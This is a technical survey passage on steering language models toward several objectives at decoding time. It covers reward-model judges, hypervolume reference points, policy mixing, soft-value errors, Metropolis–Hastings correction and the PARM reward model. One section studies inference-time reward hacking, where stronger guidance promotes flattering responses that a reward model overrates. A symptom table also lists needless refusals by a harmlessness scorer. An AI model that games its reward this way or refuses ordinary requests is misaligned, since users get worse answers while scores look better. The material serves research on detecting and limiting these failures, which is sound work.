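With two objectives, this means $v_1 - v_2$ can't fall as $w_1$ rises, although $v_1$ itself can. For example, if the second reward is always twice the first, moving weight to the first weakens the steering overall, and both rewards drop. A builder should plot both the individual rewards and their difference. If the difference falls by more than chance variation, the steering is far from optimal or the judges' ratings don't match the scorers'.

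### Judges, reference points and averages

A judge that helped train a scorer will tend to overrate that scorer's results. In Lin and colleagues' three-objective test, the reward models that labelled the training responses also graded the final answers, so any quirk the scorers learned from them could count as an improvement. Their two-objective test is less prone to this problem because people labelled the training pairs, but the judges came from the research group that built the dataset and may share its biases. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a separate 72-billion-parameter judge to detect gains that appear only in the guiding reward.

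Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model will steer. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), nine reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the language models trained against them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) was designed to predict such results better, but the rank correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and their downstream performance was only 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The exact values suggest that it ranked only six models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be chance. Neither benchmark tested token-by-token steering, so a builder still has to run the decoder to see how well a reward model steers.

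Choosing the reference point after the runs can decide which method wins. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes the worst value of each reward over all methods and settings, then subtracts 10% of the range. Suppose method A gives the results in the worked example and method B always gives (3.2, 3.2):

| Reference point | HV of A | HV of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), fixed in advance | 11.0 | 10.2 |
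| (0.7, 0.7), from the results of A and B | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| (−0.4, −0.4), after adding a method C whose worst rewards are 0 | 14.4 | 13.0 |

Adding C to the comparison reverses the ranking of A and B, even though their own answers haven't changed. The rule keeps every result inside the measured area, but a builder can also do that by choosing a low reference point before the test. Scales can be set in advance too. *APEX* (2026), which concerns image generation, divides some of its rewards by fixed upper bounds before computing HV.

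Averages over the grid can hide settings where users get worse results. Chen and colleagues' method had a higher overall MIP than GenARM (0.723 versus 0.684), but a lower MIP for users who wanted only harmlessness and humor (0.810 versus 0.907). *Which Preferences to Train On?* therefore also reports the lowest weighted sum at any setting, which in the worked example drops from 3 to 1 when the control works backwards.

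Averages over prompts have the same weakness. If 95 answers out of 100 score 3 for harmlessness and five score −10, the average is 2.35, about the same as for 100 mildly imperfect answers. The builder should also report the worst 5% of answers and compare answers to the same prompt at different weights. Refusals should be counted separately. In Karmakar and colleagues' test, policy mixing had the best safety score, 0.991, but refused 66.6% of the prompts.

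### Over-optimisation during decoding

A scorer overrates some responses, and stronger guidance makes those responses more likely. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 90% of the base policy's responses deserve a reward of 1 and get it, and 9% deserve 3 and get it. The last 1% deserve 0 but contain flattery that the reward model scores at 5. Applying the exact whole-response formula gives:

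| Guidance strength (1/β) | Average from the reward model | Average deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.44 |

At first, stronger guidance mostly promotes the good responses. Eventually it mostly promotes the flattery, and the reward model's average score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where the true reward peaks the *hacking threshold* and shows how to find it from a sample of responses with both reward-model and true-reward scores. In practice, an independent judge's scores have to substitute for the true reward.

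Their main theorem covers methods that select among complete responses, such as best-of-N. It states that as guidance grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once, whatever the true reward is. This claim is too strong, because the curve can have several peaks if quality rises and falls several times as the reward model's score increases. A builder should therefore test a wide range of strengths instead of stopping at the first decline.

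Wang and colleagues observed over-optimisation in token-by-token steering. They ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B at strengths from 0.5 to 2.0 and had GPT-4 compare 300 answers with the unsteered model's. They saw no sign of over-optimisation at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward rose but the share of wins and ties fell below 40%, so choosing the strength by reward alone would have led to one of the worst settings.

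Capping each token's reward at 5 lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's verdicts at the higher strengths. With a cap of 2, the problem did not appear at any strength Wang and colleagues tried. All candidates with rewards above the cap get the same score, so only the base policy's probabilities distinguish them. Wang and colleagues also prove that capping limits the KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, steering can't multiply any probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$, so the divergence is at most $B/\beta$. When the cap applies to single tokens, so does this limit. At a cap of 2 and a strength of 2, the limit is 4 per token, which is far too loose to explain the result by itself.

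Very strong guidance can lower even the reward used for guidance, as the early tests of ARGS showed. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) attributes degenerate text to unreliable scores for improbable tokens, so it excludes them, much as a short candidate list does.

With several objectives, over-optimisation is most likely where one scorer has all the weight. The independent judge may then rate answers as less helpful at a helpfulness weight of 1 than at 0.8, which would make the plotted front bend back at that end. If this happens, the builder should lower the guidance strength or cap the helpfulness scorer rather than restrict the weights users can choose, which would only hide the problem.

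### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster, with gaps between them | Scorers that learned nearly the same thing; weak guidance; conflicts between separately trained scorers | Each scorer alone, then its accuracy on pairs where the labels disagree |
| A weight has no effect until it suddenly dominates | Scorers with unequal spreads; greedy decoding or very strong guidance | Spreads on the test prompts; the same sweep with sampling and a lower strength |
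| Long outputs turn to gibberish | Excessive guidance; a scorer unreliable on partial text; too many improbable candidates | KL divergence per token from the start of the answer to the end; a shorter candidate list |
| Needless refusals | A harmlessness scorer that favours any refusal, or has too large a scale | Refusals on ordinary requests, including at a harmlessness weight of 0 |
| The guiding reward rises while the judge's score falls | Over-optimisation | Lower strengths and capped rewards |

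When scorers have unequal spreads, a weight can seem to have no effect across most of its range. If one scorer's spread is a tenth of the other's, it reaches equal influence only at a weight of 0.91. Karmakar and colleagues measured a typical spread of 0.0008 for honesty and 0.0050 for harmlessness. With equal weights on three objectives, honesty gets about 9% of the influence under their formula, instead of a third. When they turned off rescaling, honesty fell the most and safety hardly changed.

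Greedy decoding also causes sudden jumps, because a small change in the weights has no effect until another token overtakes the leading one. The rest of the answer may then change too.

If the model still refuses ordinary requests when the harmlessness weight is zero, the refusals probably come from the base policy or the helpfulness scorer. A test of only dangerous requests can't reveal this, because refusing is often the right answer.

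Clustering is harder to diagnose. Lin and colleagues found clusters and gaps in GenARM's results on helpfulness and harmlessness, which they attribute to training the two scorers separately. Unequal scales can produce the same pattern, so the builder should first calibrate the scorers and repeat the sweep. If each scorer works alone but the results for mixed weights still cluster, separate training becomes the more likely cause.

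## Why separately trained scores do not add up to the best combined policy

Even if every scorer is perfect, results can cluster at mixed weights because the sum of the scores can still favour the wrong tokens. The cause depends on the kind of scorer. Average values leave out the steering of later tokens, soft values leave out conflicts between the objectives, and ARMs leave out how likely the base policy is to generate each ending.

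Three small examples separate these errors. In each, the base policy opens with token A or token B with equal probability, and then has two possible endings. The two objectives each have a weight of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. Each pair in the table gives a finished response's rewards for the two objectives.

| Example | Endings after A | Endings after B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (6, 6) or (0, 0), equally likely | (4, 4) either way |
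| Conflict | (4, 0) or (0, 4), equally likely | (3, 3) either way |
| Long shot | (0, 0) with probability 0.9, (3, 3) with 0.1 | (2, 2) either way |

The two endings after B are always equally likely. With perfect scorers, the different ways of steering open with A this often:

| Scores added | Gamble | Conflict | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Soft values | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
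| ARM scores | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Optimal policy | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

### Average values leave out later steering

In the gamble, the average reward is 3 after A and 4 after B for both objectives. The weighted sums are also 3 and 4, so A has probability $e^3/(e^3+e^4) = 0.27$. These average values do not include the effect of steering after the first token, as in the example of the president's tweets. The soft value of A, $\log\big((e^6+e^0)/2\big) = 5.31$, includes that effect and raises the probability of A to 0.79.

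This error also occurs with a single objective. Soft values remove it but introduce another that appears only with several objectives.

### Soft values leave out conflicts between objectives

Suppose the objectives in the conflict example are helpfulness and harmlessness. After A, the answer is either helpful or harmless, but never both. A policy steered only for helpfulness could reach the helpful ending nearly every time, so the soft value of A for helpfulness is $\log\big((e^4+e^0)/2\big) = 3.33$, and its soft value for harmlessness is the same. The weighted sum is 3.33, which is more than the 3 available after B, so the decoder starts with A 58% of the time.

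No single ending has both of those high rewards. Every ending after A has a weighted reward of 2, so the optimal policy starts with A only 27% of the time. Adding the soft values is worse here than not steering at all. It gives an average weighted reward minus KL penalty of 2.41, compared with 2.5 for the base policy and 2.62 for the optimal one.

A weighted sum of soft values always errs in this direction. To prove it, take some unfinished text $s$ and write $V^{(i)}_{\text{soft}}(s)$ for the soft value of objective $i$ alone. For each possible completion, define

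$$u_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r_i/\beta} \mid s\big]},$$

which averages 1 over the base policy's completions. For weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean, so $\prod_i u_i^{w_i} \le \sum_i w_i u_i$. Averaged over completions, the right side is $\sum_i w_i = 1$. Multiplying out the denominators gives

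$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta} \mid s\big] \;\le\; \prod_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r_i/\beta} \mid s\big]\Big)^{w_i}.$$

This is Hölder's inequality. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ turns it into a statement about soft values:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i V^{(i)}_{\text{soft}}(s).$$

The two means are equal only when all the $u_i$ with positive weight are equal. The sum is therefore exact only if the rewards with positive weight differ by constants across all the ways the base policy might finish the text, and is too high otherwise. It is exact for the gamble, where the two rewards are identical, and for any text where one objective has all the weight.

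An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every candidate token, since the softmax cancels it. In the conflict example, the overestimate is 1.33 for A and zero for B. Adding soft values therefore biases the text towards openings after which the objectives conflict.

When guidance is weak, a soft value is roughly the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. For two objectives, the overestimate is then about

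$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{base}}(r_1 - r_2 \mid s).$$

The gap between the summed-score policy and the optimal policy shrinks as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 4$, the summed soft values give A a probability of 0.47 in the conflict example, close to the optimal 0.44.

A builder can use the same approximation to choose between the two kinds of value. With equal weights and equally variable rewards, summed soft values are more accurate if the rewards tend to rise and fall together across completions, as in the gamble, and summed average values are more accurate if one tends to rise as the other falls, as in the conflict. Those two examples are the extremes. A builder can estimate the actual correlation by sampling several completions for each of a few hundred prefixes and scoring every completion with both reward models. The correlation is worth calculating separately for dangerous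 and ordinary requests, because dangerous ones may well look like the conflict and ordinary ones like the gamble.

### Mixing aligned models makes the same error

Policy mixing multiplies the next-token probabilities of several aligned models, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose that model $\pi_i^*$ is exactly optimal for objective $i$, with the same base policy and the same $\beta$ as the others. The exact token rule then says that

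$$\pi_i^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{V^{(i)}_{\text{soft}}(sa) - V^{(i)}_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Raising these to the powers $w_i$ and multiplying them gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i^*(a \mid s)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V^{(i)}_{\text{soft}}(sa)\Big),$$

so mixing optimal models token by token is the same as adding soft values. In the conflict example, both aligned models open with A 58% of the time, and so does the mixture. The models only disagree at the next token, where each picks its own favourite ending 98% of the time. By then the mixture has already committed to A.

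Multiplying the probabilities of *whole* responses gives the optimal combined policy, because $\prod_i \pi_i^*(y \mid x)^{w_i}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. The error in token-by-token mixing comes from rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives an example in which the first token is either A or B, and two models assign the same probabilities to each. The models also agree on everything that follows A, but disagree on what follows B. Mixing picks B 5/8 of the time, but the optimal policy picks it half the time.

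### ARMs count every ending equally

An exact ARM gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Its probability for an opening is therefore proportional to the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ over all possible endings, regardless of how likely the base policy is to write each one. In the long shot, this sum is $e^0 + e^3 = 21.1$ for A and $2e^2 = 14.8$ for B, so the ARM gives A a higher probability and the decoder opens with it 59% of the time. The optimal policy weights the endings by their base probabilities, which gives $0.9 \times e^0 + 0.1 \times e^3 = 2.9$ for A and $e^2 = 7.4$ for B, so it opens with A 28% of the time.

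GenARM multiplies in the base policy's probability for the next token but not for the tokens after it, so an opening can score well just by having many possible endings. If B had four equally likely endings instead of two, all with a reward of 2, the ARM would lower A's probability to 0.42, even though the optimum would still be 0.28. When $\beta$ is not 1, the ARM also sums $e^{r}$ where the optimal policy needs $e^{r/\beta}$.

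Most endings never appear in a real ARM's training data, so its error depends on how it generalises and could be smaller or larger than an exact ARM's.

The DPO difference used in Integrated Value Guidance avoids this error if the DPO model is optimal and its reference is the base policy. The formula for $\pi_i^*$ then gives the log-ratio of the two models as a difference of soft values, which already accounts for the base policy's probabilities. But the conflict error remains when there are several objectives.

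### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the conflict problem long before anyone steered language models this way. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward. Every subagent reports a Q-value for each action, its expected total reward after that action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

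Whether this works depends on how the subagents learn. With Sarsa, each subagent learns to predict its own reward given how the whole agent actually behaves, and Russell and Zimdars show that the combined agent then reaches the optimal policy. With Q-learning, each subagent's values are calculated as if it will make all the later decisions itself, and the combined agent does not reach the optimal policy. In the conflict example, two Q-learning subagents would both value A at 4, each value being based on that subagent's preferred ending. The arbitrator would pick A and get a weighted reward of 2 instead of the 3 available from B.

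In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) studied the version closest to guided decoding, in which the objective also rewards randomness in the robot's actions. They trained one policy for each task and averaged the policies' soft Q-functions, and a robot arm could then stack Lego bricks while avoiding a tower of other bricks. They acknowledged that the average is generally not the correct Q-function for the combined task, but proved that the resulting loss is bounded by how much the separate policies diverge. The combination is close to optimal if the policies favor the same action, or if the choice that matters for one task makes no difference to the other.

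If the combined reward is $\beta \log \sum_i w_i e^{r_i/\beta}$, a smooth version of the largest reward, soft values do combine exactly, because the averages of $e^{r_i/\beta}$ add up with weights $w_i$. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that this corresponds to achieving one task *or* another, and they consider achieving both more useful for robots. Someone who asks for a helpful and harmless answer also wants both.

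*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) calls the summed values optimistic because they add up the best outcome for each task as if all of them could be had at the same time. Its test tasks resemble the conflict example, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in some places and (0.75, 0.75) in another. On a small grid and with a simulated moving point, the policy from summed values did not head for the shared reward, which is the best choice at equal weights.

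They also tried a pessimistic method, which evaluates each existing policy on the new combined reward and uses the highest result. That result never exceeds the true optimal value. In the conflict example, the helpfulness policy receives a weighted reward of 2 after A and incurs a KL penalty of 0.60, so the pessimistic value of A is 1.40. The true value of 2 lies between this and the optimistic value of 3.33. A policy steered by the pessimistic values would choose A first only 17% of the time. The method also failed on the grid and the moving point, but it succeeded with a simulated four-legged robot.

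Hunt and colleagues then prove that subtracting a correction from the summed values gives exactly the optimal ones, and they train a network to predict it. For text generation, the correction is the Hölder gap. With two objectives it equals

$$-\beta \log \sum_{y} \pi_1^*(y \mid s)^{w_1}\, \pi_2^*(y \mid s)^{w_2},$$

where $y$ runs over all completions of $s$. The sum is 1 if the two aligned policies would finish the text in the same way, and it falls as they diverge. After A in the conflict example, it is $2\sqrt{0.982 \times 0.018} = 0.266$, and the correction is 1.33.

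The corrected policy did well on every task, but the correction depends on the weights, so its network must take them as input. Each pair of policies needs such a network, and the correction is much harder to learn for three or more objectives. A simpler version learns the correction only at equal weights and multiplies it by $4w_1w_2$ at other weights, a scaling that agrees with the weak-guidance approximation. This version did almost as well except with the moving point. The mathematics would also allow a similar network for language models, but it would be another model to run at every token.

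*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) places the Hölder bound in a broader theory that covers many ways of combining rewards. It also bounds the loss from acting on summed values. That loss depends on the size of the gaps at the states the resulting policy visits, so a large conflict in text that the decoder would never write does not add to it.

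*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) shows that any estimate of the values, including a weighted sum, gives upper and lower bounds on the true values. The method compares each state's estimate with the value implied by the estimates one step later, then assumes that the largest and smallest discrepancies could recur at every remaining step. The bounds are useful in the paper's simple test environments, but they would be loose for text. A worst-case discrepancy of 0.1 per token adds up to 50 over 500 tokens, far more than the differences between most candidates.

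### Retraining value functions on steered text

One fix, suggested by the contrast between Sarsa and Q-learning, is to train the value functions on what the steered policy does rather than on what the base policy would do. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small value model for each objective with an iterative algorithm designed to improve the KL-regularised policy at every round. It then combines the models during decoding, using the user's weights.

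The standard procedure of this type is policy iteration. Its first round estimates average values for the base policy. The second estimates the expected reward of a policy steered by those values, minus its KL penalty. In the gamble, the first round gives A a value of 3. The steered policy then gets an average reward of 5.99 after A, with a KL penalty of 0.68, so the second round gives the soft value, 5.31. If the second round left out the penalty, it would overestimate A's value, and the policy would choose A first 88% of the time instead of 79%.

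For longer responses, accuracy spreads backwards from the end, in the worst case by only one token per round. In practice, a few rounds may give most of the benefit, as Liu and colleagues found with a single objective.

If each objective has its own rounds, however, iteration cannot remove the conflict error and can even introduce it. In the conflict example, the first-round average values are 2 for A and 3 for B, which gives the optimal probability of 0.27. Further separate rounds would raise both objectives' values of A to 3.33 and the probability to 0.58. The builder could instead run the rounds on text steered by the *combined* values. The objectives' expected rewards under that shared policy then add exactly, as with Sarsa, but the result is valid only for one setting of the weights.

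MAVIS trains its value models before the user chooses any weights. By Hölder's inequality, no weighted sum of fixed value models can be exact for every choice of weights when the objectives conflict. If each model is exact when its objective has all the weight, their weighted sum must overestimate the value for some mix of the objectives.

Even so, Carleton and colleagues report that their method gives a better Pareto front than two alternatives. One fine-tunes a model for each objective and combines the models afterwards. The other trains a single value model that takes the weights as an input. That model could learn the correct values for every setting of the weights. Its poorer results therefore suggest that learning each value accurately mattered more in these tests than avoiding the error from adding them. Lin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in PARM and train one ARM jointly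 for all settings of the weights.

Most of the extra compute for iteration goes into training, because each round requires generating new steered responses and training every value model again. Decoding afterwards takes the same compute as with any other set of value models.

### Choosing among complete responses

A decoder can also correct its errors by generating several complete responses and sampling one of them. The sampling has to favour responses that token-by-token decoding produces too rarely, so the decoder needs the ratio of each response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under token-by-token decoding.

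For policy mixing, this ratio comes almost free. At each token the program multiplies the models' probabilities and adds the products over the vocabulary,

$$z_t = \sum_a \prod_i \pi_i^*(a \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i},$$

and then divides by $z_t$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. These divisions are the only difference between mixing tokens and multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. The ratio is therefore proportional to $\rho = \prod_t z_t$, the product of all the totals along the response. Each $z_t$ is 1 if the models agree on the next token and smaller if they disagree, so $\rho$ is low for responses on which the models often disagreed. In the conflict example, it is 0.266 for responses beginning with A and 1 for those beginning with B.

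*Resampling* writes $M$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $\rho$. The *Metropolis–Hastings* method starts with the first response and considers the others in turn. It switches to a new response if that one's $\rho$ is higher. If it is lower, the program switches with a probability equal to the new $\rho$ divided by the current one. In the conflict example, the chance that the final response begins with A falls towards the optimal 0.27 as the program writes more responses:

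| Responses written | Resampling | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that Metropolis–Hastings is always at least as close to the optimal distribution as resampling with the same number of responses. The result holds for KL divergence in both directions and for a wide family of other measures. The method predates their work, and Gareev and colleagues applied it to text in 2024. Returning the response with the highest $\rho$ can end up further from the target than making no correction.

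The same method works for GenARM if the program records $\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i/\beta}$ at each token. In the long-shot example, this sum at the second token is 0.138 after A and 0.5 after B. Using these sums as weights changes the probability of A from 0.59 to the correct 0.28. This removes both the counting error and the conflict error, because both affect only the choice of opening, and the ARMs' rewards for complete responses are correct. With prefix value functions, the program also needs the reward models' scores for the finished responses. Kurennoy and colleagues tested the method only on mixtures of aligned models, so how much it would improve GenARM is unknown.

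### What the corrections achieved

The test problems were small enough to calculate exactly, with three policies, a vocabulary of four tokens and responses of up to ten tokens. Sampling a second response reduced the average KL divergence from the optimal distribution by roughly 70–95%. In three of the five groups of problems, Metropolis–Hastings with 9 responses came closer to the optimal distribution on average than resampling with 51.

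Kurennoy and colleagues then trained two versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it with DPO, one for accurate answers to school arithmetic problems and one for brevity. To calculate the error exactly, they considered only continuations of up to four tokens, drawn from the reference model's eight most likely tokens. The average KL divergence halfway through an answer, at equal weights, was just 0.0013. With two responses, Metropolis–Hastings removed 96.8% of this divergence and resampling removed 76.0%.

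The errors add up over a full answer. The lower bound on the average divergence of token-by-token mixing from the whole-response product ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, depending on the weights. On HH-RLHF, with one model trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.28. In both cases it was highest at equal weights.

Correcting these errors improved the arithmetic answers slightly. Over 1,319 test questions, choosing among three responses raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Choosing among 17 raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points and shortened the answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Resampling did about as well, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.14 points. Taking the most common answer among the same 17 responses raised accuracy by a further 1.2 to 1.6 points but returned longer answers.

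On HH-RLHF, the correction made the answers slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The weighted sum of rewards fell at helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and showed no clear change at 0.25. These results are consistent with the theoretical guarantee, which is for a better balance between reward and KL divergence, not a higher reward. The guarantee also assumes that each model is optimal for its own reward, and DPO training only approximates that. The correction may therefore not help a builder who wants the highest reward-model score.

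Writing three responses in parallel increased the average waiting time by 16–20% but roughly tripled the number of generated tokens, which matters more on a busy server. As with best-of-K, the user also can't read the answer while the model writes it.

Long answers are a harder problem, because a method can only select from the responses the decoder generated. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of responses needed to get close to the optimal distribution can grow exponentially with length. This number is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the optimal distribution from the decoder's, so a divergence of 2 requires about 7 responses and a divergence of 10 requires about 22,000.

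Many builders may not need a correction. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combined models token by token without one and compared the results with models trained by reinforcement learning on the combined reward. The mixtures recovered most of the improvement in reward, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs. On mathematics problems, mixing a model trained for correctness with one trained for response length came close to the jointly trained model on both measures, while each model alone matched it on at most one. The models were small, mostly based on Qwen3-0.6B, and some mixtures needed extra guidance strength because the models' changes partly cancelled. Hamidieh and colleagues also note that token-by-token mixing is close to the whole-response product when the totals $z_t$ hardly depend on the text written so far.

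A builder can check this before implementing a correction by generating several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and recording $\rho$ for each response. The logarithm of the average $\rho$, minus the average of $\log \rho$, is on average a lower bound on how much closer either correction would bring the decoder to the optimal distribution. For two responses with $\rho$ of 1 and 0.266, this difference is 0.20. A large value shows that a correction is worth trying, but a small one is less conclusive because the decoder may rarely write the responses that would reveal the problem.

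## Training one reward model that takes the weights as input

The conflict error arises because each scorer learns one objective separately and the program combines the scores only during decoding. PARM (Lin et al., ICML 2025) is a single ARM that learns to combine the objectives during training. It takes the preference weights as an input, so its score for a token can depend on how much the user cares about each objective.

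Lin and colleagues criticize GenARM's use of separate ARMs for two reasons. With $k$ objectives, the decoder has to run $k$ ARMs at every token, while PARM needs one pass for any number of objectives. Each ARM also trains without the others' labels, so their scores may conflict when added. Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's clustered results to this conflict.

### Training on random weights

PARM's parameters, $\theta(w)$, change with the weights $w$. Training minimises the ARM loss averaged over random weights:

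$$\min_{\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\ell_{\text{ARM}}\big(\pi_{\theta(w)}, D_i\big)\Big],$$

where $D_i$ is the set of comparisons labelled for objective $i$ and $\Theta$ is everything that training can adjust. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw random weights that are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. Compute the ARM's parameters for those weights.
3. For each objective, draw a batch of comparisons and compute the ARM loss on it.
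4. Multiply each loss by its objective's weight and add the results.
5. Adjust $\Theta$ to lower the total.

To answer a user, the program computes $\theta(w)$ once and then decodes as it would with a single ARM.

The objectives' labels often disagree, and this loss settles the disagreement by something like a vote. For given weights, it is lowest when the ARM's probability that one response beats another equals the weighted average of the separate objectives' probabilities. In the example of the president's tweets, the parody scores 1 less than the forgery for helpfulness and 5 more for harmlessness. Annotators judging helpfulness would therefore choose the parody 27% of the time, and annotators judging harmlessness 99% of the time. With $\beta_r = 1$, the parody's lead over the forgery would be:

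| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Lead in the weighted sum of rewards | Lead that minimises PARM's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.72 |
| 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the outputs of perfect separate ARMs would give the middle column. PARM matches that column when one objective has all the weight, but its leads at mixed weights are too small, and at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it ranks the forgery first. This happens because a vote can't exceed 100%, so a huge advantage in harmlessness counts for little more than a clear one.

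This gives the weights a different meaning, though not an absurd one. A helpfulness weight of 0.8 corresponds to what a group of annotators would choose if 80% of them judged by helpfulness. But MIP is based on the weighted sum of rewards, so it penalises the difference. Lin and colleagues describe the trained ARM as Pareto-optimal for each setting of the weights, but this applies to the training losses and doesn't guarantee the best trade-off between the rewards of the generated answers.

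### Low-rank adaptation with the weights in the middle

An ARM can have billions of parameters, and a network that computed all of them from two or three weights would be enormous. Lin and colleagues avoid this by modifying low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which they also used for the separate ARMs. If a layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a frozen $m \times n$ matrix $\theta_0$, LoRA changes the matrix to

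$$\theta = \theta_0 + s\,BA.$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the $n$ input numbers to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ expands those to $m$ numbers. The scaling constant $s$ is fixed. If the layer is $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$, then $\theta_0$ has a million entries, but at rank 8 $A$ and $B$ together have only 16,000.

PARM puts a small $r \times r$ matrix between the two, and this matrix depends on the weights:

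$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(w)\,A.$$

Lin and colleagues split the correction into a part that is the same for every user and a part that varies:

$$B\,W(w)\,A = B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2 W_2(w) A_2, \qquad W_2(w) = \sum_i w_i M_i.$$

Each objective has its own matrix $M_i$. Both parts have rank 4 in the experiments, so each $M_i$ is $4 \times 4$. For the $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ layer and three objectives, the count is:

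| | PARM | Three separate LoRA adapters of rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ matrices | 16,000 | 48,000 |
| Shared matrix $W_1$ | 16 | – |
| Three matrices $M_i$ | 48 | – |
| Total | 16,064 | 48,000 |

A fourth objective would add 16 parameters to this layer with PARM and 16,000 with another separate ARM.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the middle matrix makes the adapter more expressive. Let $b_i$ be the columns of $B$ and $a_j$ the rows of $A$. Ordinary LoRA pairs each column with one row, so $BA = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices. The middle matrix $W$ allows every column to pair with every row, $BWA = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, b_i a_j^\top$. If $A$ and $B$ both have rank $r$, the $r^2$ matrices $b_i a_j^\top$ are linearly independent, so at rank 4 there are 16 matrices to combine instead of 4.

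The proof is correct, but the comparison treats $A$ and $B$ as fixed. Ordinary LoRA also trains them, and it could learn the product $BW$ as its own $B$. At any single setting of the weights, ordinary LoRA can therefore represent everything that PARM's adapter of the same rank can. PARM's adapter has an advantage only when several settings share the same $A$ and $B$. Each objective can then adjust 16 numbers in the part that varies with the weights, compared with 4 if the middle matrix were diagonal.

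Because $W_2(w)$ is a weighted sum of the matrices $M_i$, PARM's parameters at mixed weights are exactly the weighted average of its parameters at the single-objective settings. PARM is in effect weight merging applied to reward models, except that its training includes the mixtures and can adjust the $M_i$ until their averages work well.

### How PARM compares with separate ARMs

Three groups have compared PARM with GenARM. Their reward scales and test weights differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

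| Test | HV: GenARM | HV: PARM | MIP: GenARM | MIP: PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | 99.34 | 113.38 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Lin and colleagues, Alpaca-65B | 114.76 | 121.73 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Lin and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three objectives | 44.38 | 82.12 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| *UniARM*, Alpaca-7B | 97.68 | 108.95 | 1.78 | 2.75 |
| *UniARM*, Alpaca-65B | 111.72 | 120.85 | 1.99 | 3.52 |
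| *UniARM*, Tulu-2-13B, three objectives | 97.37 | 119.16 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| Chen and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | 110.66 | 102.64 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| Chen and colleagues, Alpaca-65B | 262.23 | 221.96 | 0.722 | 0.657 |

The steered models all date from 2023. The Alpaca tests balance helpfulness against harmlessness and use 7-billion-parameter scorers, even for the 65B model. The three-objective tests add humour.

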